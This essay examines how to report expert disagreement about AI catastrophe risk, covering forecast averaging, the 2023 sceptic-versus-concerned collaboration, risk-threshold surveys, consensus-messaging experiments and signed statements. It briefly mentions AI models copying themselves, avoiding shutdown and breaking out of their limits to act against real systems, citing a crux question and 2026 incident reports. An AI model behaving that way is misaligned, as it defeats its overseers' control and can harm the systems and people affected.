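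The choice of average matters when someone has to make a decision with the result. The simple mean suits a minister who thinks the experts hold rival theories, one of which is right, while the geometric mean of odds suits one who sees their estimates as noisy readings of the same quantity. In a discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in these estimates, the essay's author calls the geometric mean of odds a sound default but says there is also a reasonable argument for the simple mean.

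### One panel, two decisions

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and that a policy costing 4 units would halve the risk. The expected benefit of the policy is half the probability of catastrophe multiplied by 100. At the median that is 2.5 units, less than the policy costs. At the mean it is 8.2 units, about twice what it costs. (At the geometric mean of odds it is 3.3, so the policy fails again.)

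Only four of the ten experts give an estimate above the break-even probability of 8%, so if they voted on their own estimates, they would reject the policy by six to four, even though the mean estimate easily justifies it. This happens because the two sides have very different amounts at stake. Each of the six opponents expects a net loss of 1.5 to 4 units from the policy, while the expert who estimates 80% expects a net gain of 36.

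A minister can check how far her decision depends on the most worried experts. If she removes the expert at 80%, the mean is 9.2% and the policy still passes. If she also removes the expert at 40%, the mean falls to 5.4% and the policy fails. So if she adopts the policy because of the mean, she is giving real weight to at least one of these two experts, and she ought to be able to explain why.

### What a range leaves out

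A reader who sees "the middle half of estimates run from 1% to 20%" learns that the experts differ and roughly by how much. But this summary leaves out the most and least worried experts, who decided the policy question. "From 0% to 80%" includes them, though it gives one expert at each end as much prominence as the eight in between.

A writer can instead show every answer, in one line of text for ten experts or in a chart for a large survey. Grace charted every respondent's estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome, sorted by size. Her charts for the 2016 and 2022 surveys show that the share of researchers who put it at 50% or more grew from 3% to 9%, a change that could easily not show up in a median.

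Even a chart of every expert's best guess leaves out how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, finds that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each account for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. A chart of best guesses may well omit about half of the total uncertainty, though the finding covers questions about AI progress in general, and the proportions for extinction could be quite different.

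Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that it is wrong to ask experts for a single probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The sides you have seen suggest a one in three chance of rolling a star. But you have firm evidence for only one starred side in six, and as many as four could have stars. Lohn calls the one in six "Belief" and the four in six "Plausibility", and the gap between them is due to ignorance.

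An expert who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 25% might mean that she has 25% confidence that it will happen and 75% that it won't. Or she might have almost no evidence either way, 0.1% for and 0.3% against, and be ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Both are consistent with a probability of 25%. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is.

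Those are good questions, and a journalist could ask them too. But the answers may not help anyone who has to make a decision. If the minister treats Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, which Lohn says is not always appropriate, the second expert's answers imply that her policy is worth anywhere from 0.05 to 50 units.

### How to build a disagreement map

Two of the ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, so any chart of the estimates would show them agreeing. Suppose the first is 90% sure that AI far more capable than people will arrive this century, but sees only a 5.6% chance of catastrophe if it does. The second thinks such AI has a 10% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Both pairs of numbers multiply to about 5%. If such AI arrives, the first expert's estimate will rise only to 5.6%, while the second's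 will rise to 50%.

A disagreement map is meant to show which assumptions divide experts. To build one, a researcher asks every expert the same precisely worded question, works out which assumptions the answers depend on, and asks everyone about those too. Assumptions that the groups share can't explain their disagreement, so the map shows the ones they differ over, ideally with the number of people on each side and the evidence that would change their minds.

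The fullest attempt so far is a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI were recruited to work together for eight weeks, reading, forecasting and arguing by text and video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The main question was about an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the team defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

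| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms people's thinking in over 95% of economically relevant areas | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

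Eight weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups, and some of the narrowing had other causes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap very well, since each group could summarise the other's case accurately.

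The third row of the table shows that both groups expected very powerful AI this century, so a difference on that point doesn't explain their disagreement either. They differed over what would follow, and Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to four assumptions: how long AI would take to far surpass people in every domain, including physical ones; how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction; whether killing every living person would remain difficult even for an advanced AI; and how well society would respond to the danger.

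These disagreements rested on differences in outlook that have little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of the dangerous behaviour actually happening.

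The last row may be the most useful for a journalist. The groups' estimates were 30% and 40% when the question covered a thousand years and included, besides extinction, outcomes such as the loss of half the world's population or a collapse in human well-being. Much of the disagreement between 0.12% and 20% seems to be about how soon things might go wrong and how badly. The team changed both the time span and the list of outcomes, so we can't tell which change did more to narrow the gap.

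This map covers two groups picked for their disagreement, so it doesn't show how many experts hold each view, and it leaves out everyone in the middle. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and all 11 concerned participants were specialists, which makes it hard to separate differences of opinion from differences of profession. The specialists also came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and from the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. A newspaper would do best to print a map like this next to a chart from a broad survey.

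### When disagreement is a reason to wait

A minister doesn't always need to wait for her experts to resolve a disagreement this large, because sometimes it doesn't matter to her decision. If her policy cost 0.04 units instead of 4, the break-even probability would be 0.08%, and nine of the ten experts would support it even though their estimates run from 0.1% to 80%.

At a cost of 4 units, the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the line, so better information could change her mind. Suppose a study would reveal whether the four more worried experts or the six less worried ones are right. The mean estimate is 37.5% in the first group and 2.2% in the second. If every expert is equally likely to be right, the study has a 40% chance of showing that the more worried group is right.

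If she adopts the policy now, her expected net gain is 8.2 − 4 = 4.2 units. If she waits for the study and acts only if the worried group is right, her expected net gain is 0.4 × (18.75 − 4) = 5.9 units. Waiting is therefore better by 1.7 units if nothing is lost in the meantime, but acting now is better if the delay would reduce the policy's effect by more than about 23%. This calculation assumes that the study is free and certain to give the correct answer.

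Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants to find cruxes, which are questions that events will answer by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, the team expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 1.2 points. Anyone waiting for these experts to agree by 2030 could therefore expect them to remain almost as far apart as they were in 2023.

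But a finding can be worth waiting for even if experts don't agree. To show how informative the better cruxes were, the team describe a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of a finding that would cut her estimate to 6.2%. Without that finding, her estimate would rise to 29.7%. At 6.2%, it would be below the invented policy's break-even point and she would change her vote, and a one-in-five chance of that may be well worth a short delay.

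Some of the evidence the sceptics wanted may have come early. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes several incidents that surfaced in July and August 2026, in which AI models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real systems. It would be worth asking the original 11 sceptics whether these incidents count as that evidence.

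Waiting is also a choice, and it has consequences. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, we have to use rough and contested probabilities from expert judgement. It also considers the objection that this reasoning would let anyone stop anything by imagining a big enough disaster. That would be a problem if the claimed probabilities were minute, but many experts' estimates for AI are far higher. The invented policy passes at the mean because four in ten experts say 10% or more, and this result doesn't require assuming an infinite loss.

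### Putting disagreement into words

Official documents often describe expert disagreement without numbers. The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence commissioned by governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its January 2025 edition reports that some experts consider losing control of AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

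That would be a fair description of the ten invented experts, but a reader could not tell from it that only one of them thinks catastrophe likely, and might picture three camps of about the same size. This would be a mild case of false balance, which means giving sides equal space when experts are not evenly divided. The wording does show why someone who thinks the risk is modest might still want something done about it, which a median can't show. Adding a count to each "some" would fix most of the problem.

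Vague words have misled even a US president. *Value of Precision* reports that before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance".

### The case against using the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of AI extinction, however they are presented. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that an estimate without such a justification is a guess. Car insurers can use records of past accidents, but nothing like AI extinction has ever happened. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

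A forecaster's track record can't show whether they exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. To be 95% sure of telling them apart by their scores, you would need around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and around a trillion under another, far more than anyone could make in a career.

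They suspect that forecasters exaggerate, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Their last argument is that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that if it acts on a probability, it must be able to explain where the number came from. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of nearer and more measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs.

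Much of this is right. Nobody can defend an estimate of 5% over one of 7%, and the thought experiment is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that the risk is one in a million and not one in a hundred. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that the alternative to numbers is words like "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use and which people interpret in very different ways. (Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus at the time, and had earlier worked for the Forecasting Research Institute.) She adds that their opposition to restricting AI development depends on a forecast that restrictions would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much.

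Ezra Karger, an economist at the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a similar point in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says people debating AI policy already assume that the risk is big enough to matter, but seldom state the belief they start from.

The invented policy shows why this reply is strong. A minister who ignores every probability must still accept or reject the policy, and if she rejects it because of its cost, she is acting as if the risk were below 8%. Narayanan and Kapoor's test would reject it whatever the experts said, because at zero risk the policy costs 4 units and achieves nothing. In effect, the least worried person on the panel decides. A commenter on their essay also saw this, and asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

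Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept that their test is lopsided, since they say the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. They also ask forecasters to publish a clear account of their evidence and methods with every estimate, and people who make disagreement maps want much the same thing.

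### Asking whether the risk is acceptable

Hickman suggests that the exact spread of estimates matters less than what level of risk policymakers would consider unacceptably high. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, 87% of whom were serving or had served in government. They asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

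The idea has a precedent from 1942, when the physicist Arthur Compton had to weigh the chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and decide whether to go ahead.

Opinions on the acceptable level of risk varied about as much as opinions on the risk itself. In the survey, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% said they were too uncertain to name one. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put the two in the same range, and 39% put the risk in a lower range.

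An advantage of this threshold format over the others is that it can show when people with very different estimates want the same thing. One of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration wrote that policymakers should respond to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance, since both are far too high. If the ten invented experts all refused to accept a risk of 1% or more, eight of them would say the danger is already unacceptable, including four who would vote against the 4-unit policy.

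The survey's headline result, that 61% see the risk as at or above their own limit, needs more careful reporting than it has had. The 61% is 34 people, just under a third of everyone surveyed. Respondents chose from ranges, and the figure includes those whose estimate and limit fell in the same range, so it could include someone who thinks the risk is 1% and would tolerate 4%. The share whose estimates are clearly above their limits is 45%.

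The respondents came through professional networks and personal referrals, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who already see AI as an important policy issue may be overrepresented. A larger sample can't correct this if it brings in the same kinds of people, although the report's foreword describes the sample size as designed to keep the group from leaning too far either way.

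Experts may know more than voters about how likely a catastrophe is, but they have no special authority over how much danger society should tolerate. A survey that asks experts both questions makes this easy to forget. It might be better to ask experts only for their estimates and let the public set the limit on acceptable risk.

### A share is not a probability

All these formats use percentages, which sometimes mean a share of people and sometimes a probability. Even careful organisations confuse the two. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%. In the press release, IST wrote that "33% expected that scenario to occur", which turned a probability into a share of respondents. IST also left out of the release that the 61% figure came from only 56 people.

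The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier made the opposite mistake. In the first round of its expert panel, in 2025, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. It asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

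The share of experts expected to call progress rapid is different from the probability that progress will be rapid, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote isn't a 55% chance of winning. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, and so answer 23%. Another might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. The average share he expects is also 23%, so he gives the same answer even though he thinks rapid progress is quite possible and she thinks it is impossible.

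The institute sensibly asked the question indirectly, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. After readers pointed out the problem in late 2025, the institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't establish how respondents understood the question, though, and at least one panellist has said he misread it.

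The Forecasting Research Institute has since changed how it asks. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. The text reports the answer in those terms, but a journalist in a hurry will probably copy the heading above it, "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100".

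## Experiments in which people are told that experts agree

A consensus message tells an audience what share of experts agree on a claim, as in "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100." Psychologists have tested many such messages, mostly about climate change. The usual one tells people that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Reading it reliably raises people's estimates of how much scientists agree, but it is much less certain whether it also changes what they want governments to do.

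### The gateway belief model

The theory behind most of this research is the gateway belief model, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) set out in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. According to the model, a consensus message works in steps:

1. A reader learns that 97% of climate scientists agree, and raises her estimate of how many agree. This estimate is her perceived consensus.
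2. Because she now thinks that scientists agree, she becomes more confident that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and she worries about it more.
3. Because of these changes, she gives more support to action against climate change.

Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because the message has to change people's view of it before changing anything else. *The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) gives two reasons to expect the message to work. People use expert agreement as a shortcut to the truth, which is often sensible because many experts are less likely to be wrong than one. It is also easier for people to change their minds about what scientists think than to change their politics. The model predicts that the effects get smaller at each step, because the message is about what scientists have concluded and doesn't mention any policy.

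The 2015 paper used an online experiment with 1,104 Americans. Most saw one of ten versions of the 97% message, while a control group read unrelated news. Everyone answered the same questions before and after. At the start, participants guessed on average that about 67% of climate scientists agreed, and the message raised that estimate by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

The team then fitted a statistical model to the changes in people's answers, all given on scales from 0 to 100. Each extra point of perceived consensus was associated with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 points more worry. Each extra point of worry was associated with 0.19 points more support for action, and each extra point of either belief with 0.08 points more support. Multiplying the links along each route from perceived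 consensus to support, then adding the routes together, gives about 0.04 points of support per point of consensus. A 12.8-point correction would therefore raise support by about half a point out of 100.

### The dispute over indirect effects

In the 2015 paper, even that half a point is an inference from mediation, a calculation in which the message changes perceived consensus, perceived consensus changes beliefs, and beliefs change policy support. A direct measurement would instead compare the support of people who saw the message with the support of people who didn't.

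The legal scholar Dan Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the data and compared the two groups directly. After the message, their average support for action differed by 2.5 points out of 100. A difference at least that large would arise by chance 28% of the time if the message did nothing. Their average belief that climate change is happening differed by only 1.3 points. Kahan complains that the original paper hid this by reporting the changes in belief and support for both groups combined.

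He also objects that the evidence for the later links in the chain is only correlational. The experimenters randomly assigned who saw the message, but not how much each reader revised her estimate of the consensus. Suppose some readers trust scientists and raise their answers to every question, while suspicious readers raise none. Perceived consensus and support for action would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

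Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017) reply in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that a message can work through a chain of beliefs even when its total effect is too small to detect. They also say that Kahan should have compared how much people's answers changed instead of their final answers, and that his comparison was imprecise anyway because 989 people had seen a message and only 115 had not. When they compared the changes, they found clear effects on worry and on belief that humans cause climate change. The average effect on support was borderline, though a comparison of medians was more favourable.

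They are right that an experiment with a control group of 115 could easily miss a small effect. But the mediation analysis can't make up for this, because it assumes that the correlations are causal, which is the point in dispute. Larger experiments could settle whether there is a direct effect, and several teams have now run them.

### What larger experiments found

In their 2019 replication, van der Linden and colleagues showed the 97% message to half of a sample of 6,301 Americans. To disguise the study's purpose, they also asked about drunk-driving laws, the Apple Watch and Star Wars. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) had 10,527 participants on six continents. Researchers have also tested consensus messages about vaccines. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024)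 told Polish participants that 97% of medical scientists consider COVID-19 vaccines safe. A smaller vaccine experiment, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, compared 163 people who saw a consensus message with 43 who didn't.

Most of these researchers report Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

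| Experiment | Participants | Effect on perceived consensus | Direct effect on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Linden and colleagues, 2019, climate | 6,301 | *d* = 0.88 | *d* = 0.09 |
| Većkalov and colleagues, climate | 10,527 | *d* = 0.47 | *d* = 0.02 |
| *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* | 206 | *d* = 0.60 | *d* = 0.44 |
| Czarnek and Kossowska, second study, vaccines | 612 | About 9 percentage points | None detected |

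The 2019 experiment found a small direct effect on support, which rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale among people who saw the message and by 0.03 points among those who didn't. The question also asked only whether people "should be doing more or less to reduce climate change", without mentioning a law or a tax. Kahan describes an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov that did ask about policies. A consensus message made participants think it more likely that humans are changing the climate, but it didn't increase their support for policies to limit the change. Six months later, the change in belief was no longer detectable.

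In the 27-country test, the message had little or no effect on support (95% interval from −0.03 to 0.08). It slightly increased belief that climate change is happening (*d* = 0.06) and that humans cause it (*d* = 0.10). Većkalov and colleagues recruited through social media, and 68% of their participants had a university degree. Before seeing any message, participants already estimated the scientific consensus at 85% on average, so a less informed public might have more to learn. The message corrected perceptions more among people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists, mainly because their estimates had been further off. This is evidence against the concern that consensus messages persuade only people who already agree.

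Pooled results are similar. Većkalov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many experiments). In the more recent one, by van Stekelenburg and colleagues, climate consensus messages had an effect of 0.56 on perceived consensus and effects of about 0.1 on people's own beliefs and worry. The other meta-analysis covered several kinds of climate messages, including consensus messages, and found no effect on support for public action.

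The small vaccine experiment found a far larger direct effect on public support than the others in the table. But with only 43 people in the control group, the effect is little more than twice its standard error, so the true effect could be much smaller.

The Polish studies provide the best evidence for Kahan's point about correlation. In a survey of 699 people, Czarnek and Kossowska found a correlation of 0.65 between perceived consensus and support for policies such as requiring vaccination certificates at sporting events. In their experiment, however, a consensus message raised perceived consensus but did not change policy support, and a further experiment with 1,051 people gave the same result. Trust in scientists may explain the correlation, since it was closely related to both perceived consensus (0.69) and policy support (0.71).

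The Polish participants still gave estimates about six points higher a week later, so the change wasn't only politeness or short-term memory. That is a concern in all these experiments because, as Kahan notes, some people who are told "97%" and then asked for the percentage will simply repeat it. Nearly a third of the people who saw a message in the 2015 experiment answered exactly 97.

A consensus message can sometimes change what people do. In a large field study in the Czech Republic, Bartoš and colleagues told people how widely doctors trust COVID-19 vaccines, which led more of them to get vaccinated. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* cites the study as a sign of how broadly the method applies. The method may apply less well to policy. If nearly all doctors trust a vaccine, that is a good reason to take it, but whether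 the state should require it also depends on other things, such as how much you value individual freedom. Most proposals about AI catastrophe are for governments or companies to act, so they resemble the vaccine mandate more than the personal decision to get vaccinated.

### Newer tests on AI and nuclear power

Two preregistered experiments, for which the researchers published their plans in advance, have applied the gateway model to AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports that consensus messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. The messages did this indirectly, by raising perceived consensus, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope. Kahan's objection to mediation therefore applies here too.

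The messages also favoured AI. A warning about catastrophe would presumably have to work through worry instead of hope, and might lead people to want less AI research. The effect through hope was stronger among people who thought scientists could work together effectively, while the effect through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted it. A message about danger might likewise affect readers differently depending on whether they think scientists can do something about it.

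The majority of scientists who favour nuclear power is closer in size to the majorities found among AI researchers. In an experiment with 1,634 Americans, some participants read that 65% of scientists favour expanding nuclear power, while others read what share of Democrats or Republicans favour it. Those who read about scientists raised their estimates of agreement among scientists by about nine points more than the others did. But in the mediation analysis, this change was associated with slightly less favourable views of nuclear power. Every participant saw a message, so the experiment can't show whether the 65% figure raised or lowered support overall. It does show that people can accept a figure about scientists' opinions without moving towards those opinions.

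### Why forecasts of catastrophe don't fit the format

The 97% message is that nearly all climate scientists agree about something that is already happening. AI researchers' forecasts, by contrast, are spread over most of the probability scale. To turn those forecasts into a consensus message, a writer has to pick a threshold and count the experts above it.

A newspaper writing about the ten invented experts from the previous section could accurately report that "eight in ten experts see at least a 1% risk of AI catastrophe", or that "nine in ten experts think AI catastrophe is unlikely". If the gateway model is right, these messages would push readers in opposite directions. The writer would have created most of the agreement in either message by choosing which probability to use as the cutoff.

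Agreement about a forecast is also weaker evidence than agreement about a finding. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence that has accumulated over time. Climate scientists have that kind of evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues list loss of control among the AI risks for which the evidence is only partial, and say that experts therefore make very different predictions about them. If every AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5% tomorrow without any new evidence, the public would have little reason to trust that figure more than it does today.

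The size of the majority probably matters too. In the 27-country test, a third group read the 97% message and a statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This raised their estimates of how many experts hold this view (*d* = 0.23). But they were no more worried, likely to think there is a crisis, or supportive of action than people who read only the 97% message.

Većkalov and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that 88% agreement may be too low, since earlier studies found that even a little perceived dissent among scientists can weaken a message. If so, consensus messages about AI are unlikely to work well, because majorities there are mostly smaller. The other is that participants had already guessed 84% on average, so there was little misperception to correct. In the German sample, the average guess was slightly above the true figure. An accurate consensus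 message can lower perceived consensus if the audience has been overestimating it. A newspaper that wants to persuade readers by reporting what share of AI researchers are concerned would first have to find out what share its readers already assume.

Consensus messages also work poorly when someone contradicts them. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, the 97% message raised perceived consensus by 19.7 points on its own, but by only 0.5 points when participants also saw a message denying the consensus. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed two experiments in which misinformation lowered perceived consensus. They trace this effect through beliefs to lower support for action, again by mediation. Climate campaigners can try to prepare readers by warning them about misinformation. Such warnings would be dishonest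 about AI, because many of the people who dispute the danger are respected researchers giving their real opinions.

### Agreement that the risk deserves priority

A writer could instead report agreement on a narrower claim. For example, 70% of researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey said that AI safety research deserves more priority. The writer then doesn't have to pick a probability threshold.

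The gateway model gives some reason to expect a message about priorities to do better. The model's effects shrink with the distance between the message and the outcome, and a message about priorities starts much closer to policy. There is a little evidence for this. Većkalov and colleagues mention an earlier finding that telling people the public considers climate action urgent increased support for action more than telling them the public accepts that climate change is real. But the 88% message was also closer to policy, and it had no additional effect.

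A message about priorities would also have drawbacks. "More priority" might mean a slightly larger research grant to one respondent and a halt to AI development to another. Ranking AI against poverty or disease is partly a matter of values rather than expertise. A reader could accept that 70% of researchers want more safety work and reasonably reply that people in most fields want more money for research. None of the experiments described above tested such a message about AI risk, so its effect on policy support is unknown.

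### What a list of signatures can and can't show

Signed statements are the most visible displays of agreement about AI risk. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, were among the first signatories listed. The statement contains no probability, so researchers with very different estimates could sign it, which helps explain why so many people did.

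The center's stated aims were to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to create common knowledge of how many experts take them seriously. Common knowledge means that each person also knows that the others know, so a researcher who has kept quiet for fear of ridicule may speak up after seeing Hinton's name. A list of signatures suits this purpose, and it refutes the claim that no serious scientist is worried. It is much less useful for showing what most scientists think, and other researchers publicly objected to the 2023 statement.

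*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of leading AI companies, has grown to 1,386 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers asked only for US support in developing tools to control the pace of AI development.

The signatories' comments show that they signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and wants the world to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, says he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supports the idea but warns that a badly implemented version could make things worse. The headline "1,386 AI company employees call for a slowdown" would therefore be misleading, because although some of them do want a slowdown,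 the statement they all signed asks for the ability to have one.

The list doesn't show what the employees who aren't on it think. Someone may be missing because she never saw the statement, agreed with it but worried about her job, disliked one sentence, thought it too weak, or considered the whole idea foolish. The statement also doesn't give the number of people who could have signed. The signers would be 69% of that group if it had 2,000 people, but 7% if it had 20,000.

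Knowing the total would help only to set a minimum for how many agree, because any number of the people who didn't sign might agree too. Some junior employees may have signed partly because the head of their company had, and signing felt safer than explaining why they wouldn't. A survey also misses people, but it can record disagreement.

A long list of signatures doesn't show that experts agree, because almost any position can collect many signatures if enough people are asked. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees have signed the Oregon Petition, which denies that there is convincing evidence that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic warming. That is over twenty times as many names as *Pacing the Frontier* has, yet nearly all climate scientists disagree with the petition.

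It isn't clear how readers interpret signature counts. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) found that people gave higher estimates of agreement among climate scientists after reading a statement with a number than after reading one without. But a signature count doesn't show what share of people agree. Some readers may take "more than 1,000 employees" to mean nearly everyone at these companies, and others only a vocal few. The best a journalist can do is report how many people could have signed, if anyone knows, and exactly what the signers asked for.

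### A scientific body that looks for agreement

A scientific body could try to find out what the whole field thinks, including people who would never sign a statement. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to do this. It had more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, from many parts of the field. He suggests starting with a standing working group, a special track for papers that aim to build consensus, public debates on questions that divide researchers, and opinion surveys before and after the conference.

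He proposes following the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), rather than holding a vote. IPCC authors look for agreement through repeated discussion. When they can't reach it, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and their reports can include alternative interpretations and dissenting comments. A vote would be quicker and would give a clear percentage of a known number of voters. But everyone would have to answer yes or no to one sentence, and the public would learn little from a 60–40 result about why the 40% objected.

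For a journalist, the surveys may be the most useful part of the plan. They would give people who disagree a way to say so, and asking the same people before and after a debate would show whether the arguments bring them closer to agreement. However, the surveys would reach only people involved with the conference, many of whom work for companies with a financial interest in AI policy. Bommasani acknowledges this conflict of interest and thinks NeurIPS can manage it as it already does when reviewing papers.

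The proposal would probably not produce a consensus on the chance of catastrophe, and Bommasani doesn't expect researchers to agree on everything. His two examples of where they might agree are more technical: which tests of AI models are reliable enough for laws to refer to, and what should determine whether a law covers a model, such as the amount of computing power used to train it. He avoids broader questions, such as whether now is a good time to regulate AI.

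Reports that focus on points of agreement may neglect extreme risks. Bommasani notes that critics accuse the IPCC of concentrating on expected outcomes, because authors can agree on those, and of playing down more extreme possibilities. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A NeurIPS report written in the same way might therefore cover testing standards in detail and include very little on extinction, which a reader could mistake for reassurance.

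Bommasani's best answer is that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to learn more about it. The sceptics and the concerned group tried to do this in 2023, when they looked for cruxes. A journalist could report this kind of agreement without hiding the disagreement about the risk.

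## Experiments in which people are told that experts disagree

A writer can report that experts disagree instead of looking for something they agree on. Researchers have tested such reports on topics ranging from vaccines to film reviews. Readers usually notice the disagreement and become a little less convinced of the disputed claim. On average, they don't seem to lose much trust in the experts. It is harder to say whether they also give up on forming a view, because few of the experiments measured that.

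### How disagreement compares with other kinds of uncertainty

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 48 articles describing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They sorted the messages into four types: those that admit a gap in knowledge ("more research is still needed"), give a range or probability, point out that any scientific finding may change, or report that experts or studies disagree. Only reports of disagreement had consistently negative effects. In 17 of the articles, they lowered something the researchers measured, such as belief in a claim or trust in its source, and Gustafson and Rice found no positive effects.

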